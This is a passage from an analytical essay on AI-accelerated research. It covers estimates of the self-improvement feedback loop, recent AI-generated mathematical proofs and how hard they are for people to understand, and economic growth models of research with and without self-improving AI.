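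The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. Later in September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argued that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects extremely rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, but thinks that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. If the threshold is 15%, his claim implies that each point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%.

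Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research differ mainly in the evidence they use. Cunningham and colleagues start with the speed-ups that engineers report. Naam gives more weight to how slowly those speed-ups lead to better models, citing data from OpenAI, and argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Naam's approach will find a weaker feedback loop, because an engineer who writes code several times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

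METR's later findings allow a rough comparison. According to dprkay, Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. The table shows how much a 29-point rise would increase research productivity at each rate.

| Gain in research productivity per point | Gain over 29 points |
|---|---|
| 1.5% (low end of Naam's implied range) | 1.5 times |
| 3% (high end) | 2.4 times |
| 9% (estimate by Cunningham and colleagues) | 12 times |
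| 15% (threshold for self-sustaining acceleration) | 58 times |

Cotra's tenfold speed-up corresponds to a little over 8% per point, which is close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, well above Naam's and well below the threshold. If extra experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the true figure is lower and closer to Naam's. The comparison is inconclusive because it equates a researcher's speed with research productivity and counts only the past year's speed-up. But it suggests that even if a company's progress doubled and its researchers worked ten times as fast, the loop could still be too weak to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

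METR's findings weaken another part of Naam's case more, his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. Six weeks after he wrote this, METR found some, partly in models that nobody outside Anthropic could have known about. He had allowed for this possibility, noting that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

The loop could also strengthen suddenly, because people still limit it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". If AI takes over those parts, each further point of capability could raise productivity by much more than 9%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that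 the hardest tasks will be automated as smoothly as the easier ones, which sceptics dispute.

### Signs outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research in general, discoveries should also be arriving faster in public records, which anyone can check and no AI company can redact. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 METR research note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

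Counts of discoveries are harder to interpret than they look. A trivial software flaw counts as much as a serious one unless someone grades them. A count can also rise because more people are searching, even if each search is no more productive. And discoveries appear some time after the AI that made them possible, so records up to August could not show the full effect of the models released in the spring.

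The clearest public signs are in the fields Cunningham and Rush chose for their study. Mythos Preview found ten thousand serious software flaws, which would stand out in any record of computer security, and AI solved its first Millennium problem a month after the study. But computers can often check answers in these fields, so progress there is a poor guide to progress in medicine or engineering.

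Public contests could provide a better record of AI research itself. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In April, METR went through the improvements and separated the contributions of people from those of AI agents. The goal stays the same and each improvement has a date, so anyone could see a lasting change in the pace. But small models take little computing power to test, and methods that work on them may not help with the largest ones.

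Revenue is another public measure, since customers presumably pay more for AI that is more useful to them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd shows that this acceleration could have happened without a rise in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's own growth rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

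## Whether people can understand what AI discovers

Even without an intelligence explosion, progress can become too fast for people to understand if AI produces results faster than people can study them. How much this matters depends on whether people only need to know that a result is right, or also want to know why it is right or use its ideas elsewhere. In the past, one usually came with the others, because whoever found a result could usually explain it. Now people can know that a result is right without knowing why. This is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that nobody understands.

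### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about a function, called zeta, that encodes where the prime numbers are. He guessed that all of its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. If he was right, a known formula gives a very close estimate of the number of primes up to any given size.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that he guided Claude through months of work. OpenAI, by contrast, got most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. Despite his close involvement, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

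Alpöge published no paper, only a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Alpöge first said that a written version filled more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

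Checking the proof took about a day. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some subtly different statement, and that every step was valid (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several independently written programs accepted the steps, and two of those programs have been mathematically proved unable to accept an invalid one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used an AI agent to help run his checks (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but the results came from ordinary programs that anyone can run again.

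People still had to check that the Lean statement of the hypothesis matched what mathematicians mean by it. That statement is short, and experts had vetted it before Alpöge used it. So to trust the result, people needed to understand a few definitions and how the checking worked, but none of the 17 million lines.

However, a Lean check covers only the Lean proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof released with it. Someone who studies the written version of such a result may be studying an argument no computer has checked.

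### What people understand of it so far

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge's short outline of the argument didn't help much. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean check was the only reason to take it seriously.

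Length was the first obstacle. Someone who read one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to get through the original proof. But on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The rewrite has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000, which the same reader could finish in about five months.

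The ideas are harder to shorten. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the argument, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, the sums would eventually exceed that limit, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

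The first attempts to explain the proof to people all stop at or near the hard estimate. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to write a guide, which grew from 164 pages the day after the announcement to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but assumes thirteen unproved hypotheses in place of the estimate's proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much shorter derivation in early December, but it also leaves out the derivation of an arithmetic bound. So within two weeks people could explain how the theorem follows from the estimate, but not why the estimate holds.

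The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians may need years to extract the main ideas of an AI proof. They would be quicker if the proof resembled ones they already know, but AI proofs tend to differ from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results each proof relies on, and finds that AI proofs are nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs. AI and human proofs also tend to differ more for theorems with more complex proofs, which are presumably the ones people most need help with.

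Mathematics produced with AI can be readable. Alpöge and two colleagues announced a proof about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids, on the same day as the Riemann proof. They also relied heavily on AI for the Euler proof, but wrote it so that people could read it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how "digested" they were, putting the Euler proof first, a new Navier–Stokes proof second and the Riemann proof last.

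### Shorter proofs

The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of that space into itself. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, an operator that maps no such part into itself. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the proof is five pages long and passed a computer check.

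An internal Claude model found this argument for a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the proof and that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces. That detail matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in a broader class of spaces. In this case, people needed far less time to understand the proof than they had spent trying to find one.

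On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). The first problem concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. The solution is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The second solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional solid. This disproof passed a check in Lean.

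Anyone can run an algorithm without knowing why it works, so people can use the linear programming result before they understand it. They would probably have to understand it to improve it or adapt it to a different problem.

### The four-colour theorem and the purpose of proof

Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the question to nearly two thousand cases and had a computer check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this made the theorem depend on something like an experiment, since no person could check the whole proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant, a program like Lean, had checked in full.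 This settled most remaining doubts about correctness but did not better explain why four colours are enough.

People understand much less of the Riemann proof than of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem. Appel and Haken devised their strategy themselves and could explain it, so only the routine checking was beyond human reach. People are still trying to work out the central ideas of the Riemann proof.

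In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston said that the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with whether it was true. He thought mathematicians should judge their work by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". By that standard, the Riemann proof has so far done only a small part of what a proof should do.

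In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. A proof people can follow lets them, at least in principle, check a theorem without trusting anybody. A reader who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted it is trusting other people and their software.

But mathematicians already trust each other about fields they don't know, as De Toffoli and Duede concede, and human checking is slow and fallible. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a proof of the same result, written without AI. One expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it. The Lean proof is much better evidence that the theorem is true than a readable draft is. De Toffoli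 and Duede are more persuasive about what mathematicians still lack than about whether to call Alpöge's code a proof.

### Building on results

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. They had proved many results by assuming some form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof turned many of these into theorems at once. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers was guaranteed to be correct only if a general form of the hypothesis held. But a theorem by itself doesn't give people new methods for other problems, which are often what they most want from a proof.

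*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages between an open problem and a lasting contribution. Somebody finds a proof, checks it and explains it. Other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao expects proofs to pile up before each later stage, which he calls "proof indigestion". A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check.

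An unexplained answer could also remove the reason to look for a better one. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids well, so they had little use for the answer. The problem was valuable because mathematicians expected to develop new methods while solving it. If AI provides an answer without methods that people can learn, mathematicians may lose interest in the problem before anyone develops those methods.

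Even without AI, one person can make progress too fast for colleagues to follow. Thurston recalled that he had proved theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. They thought he would soon leave little to prove, and his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. In later work he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, which was part of the remedy.

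Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", as they now do for solving open problems. Credit would encourage people to explain results, but it wouldn't give them more time to do so.

### When people review the work

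Programmers have long used automated tests as something like a proof checker. But tests miss things that people care about, as METR's study of rejected code changes showed, so companies also have programmers read each other's code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) is a study of 802 developers whose output doubled. If developers review all of each other's changes, doubling the number each one submits also doubles the number each has to review. They can spend twice as long on reviews, read each change in half the time or leave some of the reading to machines. The extra code in the study was apparently no worse than the rest, but even when code works, fewer of a company's staff may have read it closely, and the company may not notice until someone has to change it.

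In theoretical physics, AI has begun to find errors in the human solutions used to grade it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of those 49 were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors that the model had found.

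People could still settle these disagreements, probably because checking a disputed step is easier than doing a whole calculation. But without a human solution to compare, nobody would have known which steps to check. An expert who spent an hour on each answer could check eight in a working day, and the model could produce those eight for less than $24. Physicists mostly have no equivalent of Lean to check answers for them. They could compare the answers of several AI systems, but if the systems reason alike in physics, as they seem to in mathematics, they may also make the same mistakes.

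### More papers, not necessarily more progress

About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine. The share that use it is probably higher. Johannes Schmitt, who helped write a declaration on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, says some people publish long technical papers outside their main field that show signs of bad AI writing but don't mention AI.

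The number of papers used to be a reasonable guide to progress because writing one took effort, and the author usually learned something. It becomes a worse guide as papers take less effort to write. Tao applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. For instance, if universities reward mathematicians for the number of theorems they prove, AI can raise that number without anyone understanding more mathematics.

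More papers can also make good ideas harder to notice. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) studied citations among some 90 million papers. In fields that published more papers each year, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, and new work was less likely ever to become widely cited. Chu and Evans think overloaded readers fall back on work they already know. The evidence is indirect because citations measure attention rather than progress. The pattern may also arise because large fields have used up more of their easy ideas.

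Research on AI use supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, and most of the papers came before today's models. But both studies suggest that output can rise greatly with little or no increase in the variety of ideas that scientists take up.

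### Whether AI can help people keep up

The limit in all these cases is how much people can read and absorb. AI might raise that limit by explaining, simplifying and teaching. The best evidence that it can simplify is the Riemann proof, which Sernau's team and Claude made more than two hundred times shorter in five days. Proof checkers can also help simplify proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof checker Lean to validate and clarify a complicated proof of his. While translating it into Lean, they found a simpler replacement for one of its main ingredients.

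AI can also write proofs that experts consider readable. Tao describes a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. Referees judged both correctness and exposition, and for seven of the problems at least one AI system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But Tao also finds that AI often explains trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. A very polished proof can also be hard to learn from, because it hides the places where a human author would have struggled and a reader should slow down.

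Eight days after the announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 made an interactive introduction to the Riemann hypothesis for people outside the field, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026). Few people could have written and programmed one so quickly. It is less clear whether readers learn much from such tools, and trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. A Google tutor that teachers used with their classes in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks (Google DeepMind, June 2026). But at an American university, students in course sections with access to an AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections without it (Liu and colleagues, October 2026). Both trials involved established material, which is much easier to teach than a proof that no teacher yet understands.

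People can also ask AI to summarise what they don't have time to read. At the start of their long report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues encourage human readers to do this and tell the AI what to include. A summary helps people learn about more results, but they may understand each one less well and have to trust the AI about what matters.

Of the three senses of human pace, understanding is already hard to maintain, most visibly in mathematics. People still choose many of the problems, and Alpöge guided much of the work on his problem. But in the twelve days after he released his proof, AI also settled the two optimisation problems and the invariant subspace problem, while mathematicians were still trying to explain his result.

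## What progress would look like without self-improving AI

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, mathematicians could catch up with the proofs it has already found. The effect on technology in general is much less clear. Some economists would expect a long stagnation, while others expect steady growth, with AI as one more research tool. Vinge thought it more likely that civilisation would collapse and recover again and again.

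### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In his February 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of a catastrophe (Vinge, 2007). If it never came, he thought a plausible reason would be that people never learned to write software good enough for their hardware. Ever larger software projects would fail, so customers would stop wanting faster chips and manufacturers would improve them more slowly than physics allowed. Materials research would then stagnate for lack of better computers, and strong AI would never arrive. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

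He listed symptoms to watch for, and most of the important ones have failed to appear.

| Symptom on Vinge's list | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software still comes only from software engineering | Absent. The most capable programs come from training, and AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| Very large databases, but no software that can exploit them | Absent. Language models learn from vast collections of text |
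| Falling demand for advanced hardware | Absent. AI companies keep adding chips rapidly |
| Moore's law fails with no physical barrier in sight | Chip progress has slowed, but not for lack of demand |
| Huge software projects fail | Present, as it was in 2007 |
| No nanotechnology "general assemblers" | Present |
| No strong AI | Disputed |

The first step of Vinge's explanation was wrong, because engineers did find software that could use the hardware. In an earlier talk, Vinge (2005) had listed training, teaching and evolution among the things programming might become if the Singularity were approaching. Companies now make language models by training them. AI could still stall for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips, data or ideas, but it has already solved famous mathematical problems, so it would stall at a much higher level than Vinge had in mind.

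Vinge thought a slowdown might at least let people catch up on insights they had missed. He cited Edelson's law, which he credited to Steve Edelson, that "the number of important insights that are not being made" grows exponentially. Vinge blamed the speed of progress and the limits of human minds. Another possible reason is that the number of ways to combine findings grows faster than the number of findings. A thousand findings make about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand make about two million, so a field that doubles both its findings and its researchers has half as many researchers for each pair.

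Nobody can test this law directly, because nobody can count undiscovered insights. The law and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if most combinations are worthless. The few good ones would then take longer to find as the number of combinations grows.

Vinge sketched three long-run scenarios. In "A Return to MADness", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation, which ends in one "bad afternoon". In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people have thousands of years to work through Edelson's backlog. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, puts the Golden Age population at about 3 billion in its summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). In "The Wheel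 of Time", civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age because he thought a great disaster would happen sooner or later, whatever people planned. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

The scenarios are stories without probabilities, but they cover dangers that growth forecasts leave out. If AI fell short of everyone's expectations, nuclear weapons and environmental damage would remain, and people would have to survive them for longer without any help that better AI might have given. The same is true if governments choose to keep progress at a pace humans can follow.

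### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Vinge's Golden Age combines a falling population with continued prosperity. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, examined what a falling population does to technology, using the same equation as in his earlier work. He assumed that everyone has some chance of producing ideas, so research effort shrinks along with the population. If population falls at a rate η (eta) and technology grows at a rate g today, technology eventually stops at a level higher than today's by a factor of:

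(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

Technology reaches a limit because the total amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to what today's researchers would do in a hundred years. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population slowly vanishes.

The table shows how advanced technology would be compared with today. It uses the earlier figures of 3.1 for β, 1 for λ and 1.3% a year for technology's initial growth.

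| Yearly change in the number of researchers | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 4% | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | no limit |
| None | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | no limit |
| Down 0.5% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| Down 1% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |

The last three rows are nearly the same within the lifetime of anyone alive today. Most of the loss occurs because the number of researchers stops growing, and a decline in their number adds little to that loss for a century.

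In Jones's example, growth starts at 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year. Income per person eventually levels off at 60–90% above today's level. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would still level off, but at 170% above today's level. Jones says technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its limit, but by his formula those figures apply to a population falling by 0.5% a year. At 1% a year, it would take only about 50 to 75 years.

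Parents don't take into account the ideas their children may have, so a government might want to encourage larger families. But Jones also found that if a government waits too long, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because one more person adds very little when there is already a great deal of knowledge for each living person. In his calibration, it is too late once technology grows by less than about 0.1% a year.

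Forecasters disagree about how soon the world's population will shrink. The United Nations expects it to rise from 8.3 billion now to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue in *Terra Incognita* that UN statistics lag behind a rapid fall in births. As Kurs reports in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they put the world's fertility at no more than 2.19 children per woman, just under the roughly 2.2 needed to keep population stable. They expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They write in their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1".

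Projections beyond the peak depend almost entirely on assumptions about fertility. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the research institute IIASA, describes scenarios up to 2300. In the central one, population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. That is about 0.4% a year, a little slower than the rate in the third row of the table. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

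World population is therefore unlikely to shrink for another thirty years, and Jones says his results are not a forecast. Some of the countries that do much of the world's research will shrink sooner. China's population is already falling, and the UN thinks it could fall by more than half by 2100. But the number of researchers need not fall with the population. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (IMF, 2025) notes that when families have fewer children, they spend less on housing and childcare, which frees money for research, and more women take paid work. These shifts can make up for a falling population for decades, though not indefinitely.

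### Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon expects slow growth for a different reason. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life, and most of those changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet by 1958, and passengers fly no faster today. Cities that have built sewers can't gain as much again by building better ones. Computers and the internet transformed communication and entertainment but did much less for food, housing and transport, and Gordon argues that they raised American productivity growth for only about ten years from the mid-1990s.

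Gordon illustrates this with a thought experiment. People can either keep running water and indoor toilets but only the electronics of 2002, or have everything invented in the following decade but no plumbing. Almost everyone chooses the plumbing. This shows how valuable plumbing is, but it is weak evidence about the value of future inventions. People in 1900 would presumably have given up electric light before farming, yet electricity still transformed their lives.

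If Jones is right that researchers are in short supply, adding more of them, human or artificial, would speed up progress, but if Gordon is right that people have already made the most valuable inventions, more researchers would mostly produce smaller ones. Gordon is convincing about particular needs that technology has largely met, such as clean water and indoor heating in rich countries, but less convincing about technology as a whole. No one can list inventions that don't exist yet, and some very large needs remain, such as cures for most of the diseases of old age.

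The economic historian Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, replies that science advances when scientists get better instruments, as biology did with the microscope. On this view, the tools researchers will have are a better guide to future progress than how impressive recent inventions look.

### Steady progress with AI as a tool

AI might be such an instrument even if it never improves itself. People would still choose the problems and judge the results, and AI would make each person more productive. People who see AI as a normal technology expect something close to this.

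Jones's equation shows how much difference such a tool would make. Let T stand for the quality of researchers' tools, measured by how much one researcher achieves with them at a given level of technology. The growth rate of technology is then:

(dA/dt)/A = T · L^λ / A^β

If tools improve at a rate τ (tau) and the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the steady rate, worked out as before, is:

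g = (τ + λn)/β

Suppose AI doubles research productivity, T, once and then stops improving. Since τ is still zero, long-run growth is still λn/β, but the level of technology ends up higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(1/β). With a β of 3.1, that is a gain of about 25%.

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, growth jumps from 1.3% to 2.6% as soon as the tool arrives, but half of the extra growth is gone in about ten years. By then, ideas are harder to find than they would have been without the tool. In the long run, each new technology arrives about 17 years sooner, which is how long the number of researchers takes to double.

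Larger one-off gains follow the same pattern. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of the first ChatGPT, estimates that automating half the tasks in AI research is roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like multiplying it by ten. If AI automated 90% of the tasks in research generally, the tenfold gain would eventually make technology 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but growth would still return to its old rate.

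If the tools made researchers 10% more productive every year, growth would be 3.2 percentage points higher (10% divided by 3.1) for as long as the tools kept improving at that rate.

| Change in tools | Long-run growth if researchers increase 4% a year | Long-run growth if their number is constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | falls towards zero |
| Productivity doubles once | 1.3% | falls towards zero |
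| Productivity rises tenfold once | 1.3% | falls towards zero |
| Productivity rises 10% every year | 4.5% | 3.2% |

A tool that keeps improving by 10% a year is eventually worth more than any single breakthrough. Continued improvement could also make up for a decline in the number of researchers. If that number fell by 1% a year, tools that improved by 5% a year would be enough to keep technology growing at 1.3% a year.

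At 4.5% a year, technology would double about every 15 years, compared with every 54 years at the old rate. Institutions might just about keep up. Income per person in China grew faster than that for three decades, though China was mostly adopting technologies whose problems other countries had already faced.

The figure of 3.2 points may be too high, because past researchers also got better tools. The estimate of 3.1 for β is based only on growth in the number of researchers. If better tools also raised research productivity by 2% a year, ideas were getting harder to find faster than the estimate suggests, and β would be about 4.7. Doubling research productivity would then raise the level of technology by 16%, and raising it by 10% a year would add only 2.1 points to growth. In laboratory sciences, the tools would also have to speed up experiments, or waiting for results would soon limit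 the gains from faster thinking.

A yearly gain of 10% looks modest next to recent experience. In METR's May survey, participants estimated how much AI multiplies the value of their work, and their answers implied a rise of almost 40% a year between 2025 and 2027. Such estimates are unreliable, though. And if rapid improvement stopped after a few years, it would produce only a one-off gain, while the 3.2 points depend on improvement that lasts for decades.

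If AI doesn't supply that improvement, AI researchers, chip designers and instrument makers would have to keep improving the tools themselves while new ideas in their own fields got harder to find. With λ at 1, the number of toolmakers has to grow at β times the rate at which the tools improve, where β now describes toolmaking. If tools are as easy to improve as chips, with a β of 0.2, a 10% yearly gain requires only 2% more toolmakers a year. With a β of 1, roughly the figure that Chan and colleagues use for AI software, the same gain requires 10% more a year, which multiplies their number by about 117 over fifty years. Toolmakers are a small share of all researchers, so they could recruit from other fields for some time, but not on that scale.

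Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a 10% better tool makes its users 10% more productive, which was not true of computers.

The tools would also help the people who make them. Suppose toolmaking has a β of 1, the number of toolmakers grows by 4% a year, and each doubling in the quality of the tools makes toolmakers 1.4 times as productive. Tools then improve by 8% a year instead of 4%. If each doubling made toolmakers twice as productive, nothing would offset the growth in their number, and progress would keep accelerating. Progress with AI as a tool can therefore stay steady even if AI does some of the work of improving AI, as long as the feedback stays weak. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes one such outcome, in which the feedback only keeps the existing pace going a little longer. It compares this to extreme ultraviolet lithography,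 a very expensive method of printing chips that kept Moore's law going but did not speed it up.

### Other ways to do more research

The simplest alternative to better tools is to train more researchers in countries that now have few. South Korea has roughly six times the world average number of researchers per person. If the world reached South Korea's share over the next fifty years, with no population growth, the number of researchers would rise by about 3.6% a year. Technology would then grow by about 1.2% a year, almost its usual rate.

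So human researchers alone could keep progress going at close to its old pace into the 2070s. This assumes that new researchers would be as productive as current ones, which would require huge investment in schools, universities and laboratories, mostly in poor countries. The research workforce could expand this way only once. Afterwards growth would depend on population again, and biology limits how fast population can grow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that in models like Jones's, this limit caps long-run growth at a rate of about the same order as the fastest possible population growth.

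Better institutions would mostly bring one-off gains. Suppose scientists spend 40% of their time on grant applications and other paperwork, and a reform frees all of that time for research. Each would do two thirds more research, and technology would eventually be about 18% more advanced. That gain would be well worth having, but it would not change the long-run growth rate.

A reform that stopped many researchers from duplicating each other's work could do more, because it would raise λ. Jones gives a λ of three quarters and a β of 2 as an alternative reading of the evidence. On those figures, raising λ to 1 would increase long-run growth by a third for as long as the number of researchers kept growing. It isn't obvious what reform would achieve this, since some duplication comes from competition, which also makes researchers work harder.

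Human enhancement would mean making people better at research through drugs, genetic selection or devices connected to the brain. A one-time doubling of everyone's research output would again raise the level of technology by only 25%. To replace 4% yearly growth in the number of researchers, each generation would have to be about 2.7 times as productive as its parents, assuming 25-year generations, and no known method comes close to that. Genetic methods are also slow, because an embryo that parents select today will not do research for about 25 years.

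If enhancement ever worked that well, technology might still advance too fast for humans to follow. Vinge listed improving people biologically as one possible route to the Singularity. Enhanced researchers could design better enhancements for the next generation, creating the same kind of loop as AI that builds better AI, though a much slower one.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge recommended research on keeping old people young, partly because people who expected to live for centuries would plan further ahead. Longer careers would also increase the number of researchers. Jones mentions that population could grow despite low fertility if deaths fell to zero. But if women still had fewer than two children each over their whole lives, every generation would be smaller than the last and the population would level off. It would keep growing only if people continued to have children during their extra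 years.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a future in which AI becomes extremely capable without any single system that improves itself. He called this "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his account, companies build separate systems for separate tasks, such as translating text or designing aircraft. Developing new services is also a task, so AI can do more and more of that work. Together, the services would eventually cover anything a general AI could do, including learning to do new things.

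The argument that this automates AI research starts with a hypothesis Drexler adopts, that AI can gradually automate and speed up every human task if it advances far enough. The parts of AI research that machines don't yet do are human tasks, so AI can gradually automate and speed up those too. The reasoning is valid, but sceptics about current AI would reject the hypothesis.

A translation system is an example of what Drexler means by a service. It might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, because such knowledge improves translations, but it would still only turn one text into another. A different system would develop and upgrade it, and people could test each version before releasing it. No system would have to rewrite itself, a step he considered dangerous and unnecessary.

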